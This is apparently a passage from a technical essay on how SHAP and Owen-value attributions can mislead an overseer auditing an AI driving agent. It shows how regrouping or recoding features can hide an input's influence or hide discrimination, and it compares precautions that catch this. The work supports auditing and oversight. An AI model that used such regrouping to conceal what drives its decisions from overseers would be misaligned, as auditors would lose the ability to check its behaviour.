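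The researchers got a more worrying result without changing the model. They divided ages into 12 ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range before computing the scores. For one person, the weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth. Hwang and colleagues explain such changes with the example of a 30-year-old loan applicant. An age of 30 may be unusual among the applicants, but "under 50" is typical. Most stand-in values then fall in the applicant's own range, so replacing the age changes little.

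Similarly, when the researchers merged White and Black people into one category in the insurance data, the importance of race fell almost to zero. A score calculated from the merged category can't show whether the model treats the two groups differently. The paper says the model stayed fixed in this experiment but elsewhere describes training it on the altered feature, so part of the decrease could come from a change in the model.

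An overseer would probably not have noticed these changes by checking whether the scores still matched the model's decisions, because they still matched in at least 88% of the explanations with altered ages and at least 98% of those with altered racial categories. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this to hide discrimination, and recommend that audits examine how the data was prepared. This is good advice even if nobody intends to mislead, because an auditor who receives only the prepared data can't see what the preparation removed.

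### Comparing partitions and looking inside groups

Several precautions reduce these problems, but each one covers only some of them.

| Precaution | Effects that cancel | Absorbed inputs | Regrouping of other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several partitions | Found if a partition separates the inputs | Found if a partition separates the inputs | Found |
| Scores within each group | Usually found | Usually found | Missed |
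| Absolute values over many states | Found unless they cancel in every state | Missed | Missed |
| Shuffling inside a group | Usually found | Missed | Missed |
| Fixing the groups in advance | Missed | Missed | Prevented between reports |

None of them finds an input missing from the overseer's list, so the overseer still needs the extra group for everything else.

Comparing several partitions shows how much the scores depend on the grouping. If the overseer of the driving agent also tries $\{d, c, b\}$ and $\{l, a\}$, these groups get −1 and 7. These scores are hard to reconcile with 3 for the car, 3 for the light and 0 for the log unless the log matters. But the overseer can try only a few partitions, since even the 13 components of the PlanT scene can be partitioned in about 27.6 million ways. Two inputs that stay together in every partition tried can still cancel each other out without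 the overseer noticing. Splitting the groups with surprisingly low scores is therefore better than choosing new partitions at random.

Differences in scores between partitions can also be noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how SHAP scores vary with the sampled coalitions, the background data that supplies the stand-in values, and the model's training. The overseer should keep the model and background data fixed, then repeat the calculation for one partition to see how much its scores vary.

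Scores within each group reveal more. The second stage of the Owen value gives the log's two fields scores of 4 and −4, and divides the car's score of −1 in the group $\{d, c, b\}$ into 1.5, 1.5 and −4. It is useful to report the sum of the absolute values as well. The log then has a net score of 0 and a gross score of 8, so a reader can't mistake it for an unused input.

A single feature's score can also be zero because its effects cancel. Suppose field $a$ makes a different agent brake 4 points harder when the light is at its green baseline, but 4 points less when the light is red. At a red light, the Shapley value of $a$ is the average of 4 and −4, which is 0. Its Owen value is also 0 if $a$ and the light are in different groups. The ablation score of $a$ is −4, so comparing the effect of removing $a$ with the effect of adding it alone, as AGREED does, would still reveal that it matters.

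### Absolute scores over many states

Looking at more than one state would also reveal the influence of field $a$, since its score is 4 whenever the light is green. The overseer has to average the absolute values of the scores, because positive and negative scores from different states could otherwise cancel. Many scientists already do this with SHAP and discard the features with the lowest averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) asked whether a low average shows that a model doesn't need a feature.

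A model can depend on a feature even if the feature's average SHAP value is exactly zero. In one counterexample, there are two features, and all observations lie on a ring when the features are plotted against each other. The model's output clearly depends on both features, but the first has a SHAP value of 0 at every point on the ring. SHAP with independent draws combines the two features freely, so it also evaluates the model at points off the ring, such as the middle. The outputs there can exactly cancel the first feature's effect on the ring. The researchers had to search for such a function with an optimisation program, so the example shows that the problem is possible but not that it is common.

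Their solution is to shuffle the data first. They rearrange the values of each feature independently among the observations, then use the shuffled observations both as the cases to explain and as the stand-in values. If the model's output is always between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute score on such data is at most $\epsilon$, they prove that some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

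$$\text{average of } (f - g)^2 < d^2 \epsilon$$

where $f$ is the model and $d$ is the number of features. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, with an additional term for its estimation error.

The guarantee requires very small scores. With the 73 features of the PlanT scene, $\epsilon$ must be about 0.000002 to keep the average squared difference below 0.01. If the result also holds for whole groups, which seems likely but is not part of the paper, 13 components would need an $\epsilon$ of about 0.00006. This is a worst-case bound, so discarding a feature with a somewhat higher score may often be harmless. The average is also taken over shuffled observations rather than real ones, so if realistic combinations are rare among them, $g$ could be less accurate in the situations the agent meets.

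It matters whether the overseer shuffles groups as units or also shuffles the features inside them. Suppose each field in the driving agent's log is active in half of all scenes, and the baseline is an inactive field. The log's score is then 4 when only $a$ is active, −4 when only $b$ is active, and 0 otherwise.

| Average score of the log | Fields vary independently | Fields always match |
|---|---|---|
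| Ordinary average | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 2 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values after shuffling inside the log | 2 | 2 |

If the fields always match, the log's effects cancel in every recorded scene, and taking absolute values alone doesn't reveal them. Moving the whole log between scenes doesn't either, because the fields still match. Shuffling $a$ and $b$ separately creates scenes in which only one is active and shows that the agent reads them. These scenes may never occur in normal driving, so the result mainly shows what would happen if one field failed.

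Shuffling inside a group has limits too. It doesn't show which feature in the group is responsible, and it can't separate the effect of $b$ from that of the car if they share a group. It can also give the car a distance and a closing speed that make no sense together.

### Fixing the groups in advance

An overseer who sees the scores before choosing the groups can easily favor a reassuring partition, even without bad intent, because people tend to investigate strange results and accept familiar ones. Choosing the groups first removes this temptation and makes later reports comparable. The overseer should also record how each feature is encoded and the stand-in values, because Hwang and colleagues' results show that the scores can change even if the list of features stays the same.

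But a partition chosen in advance can still be bad. The groups $\{d, c, l\}$ and $\{a, b\}$ give scores of 6 and 0 whether the overseer chooses them before or after seeing the results. A strict rule that groups must be chosen in advance would also prevent the overseer from using methods such as AGREED, which have to examine the model to find groups. A sensible compromise is to always publish the scores for the original partition and report any later groupings separately, with the reason for trying each.
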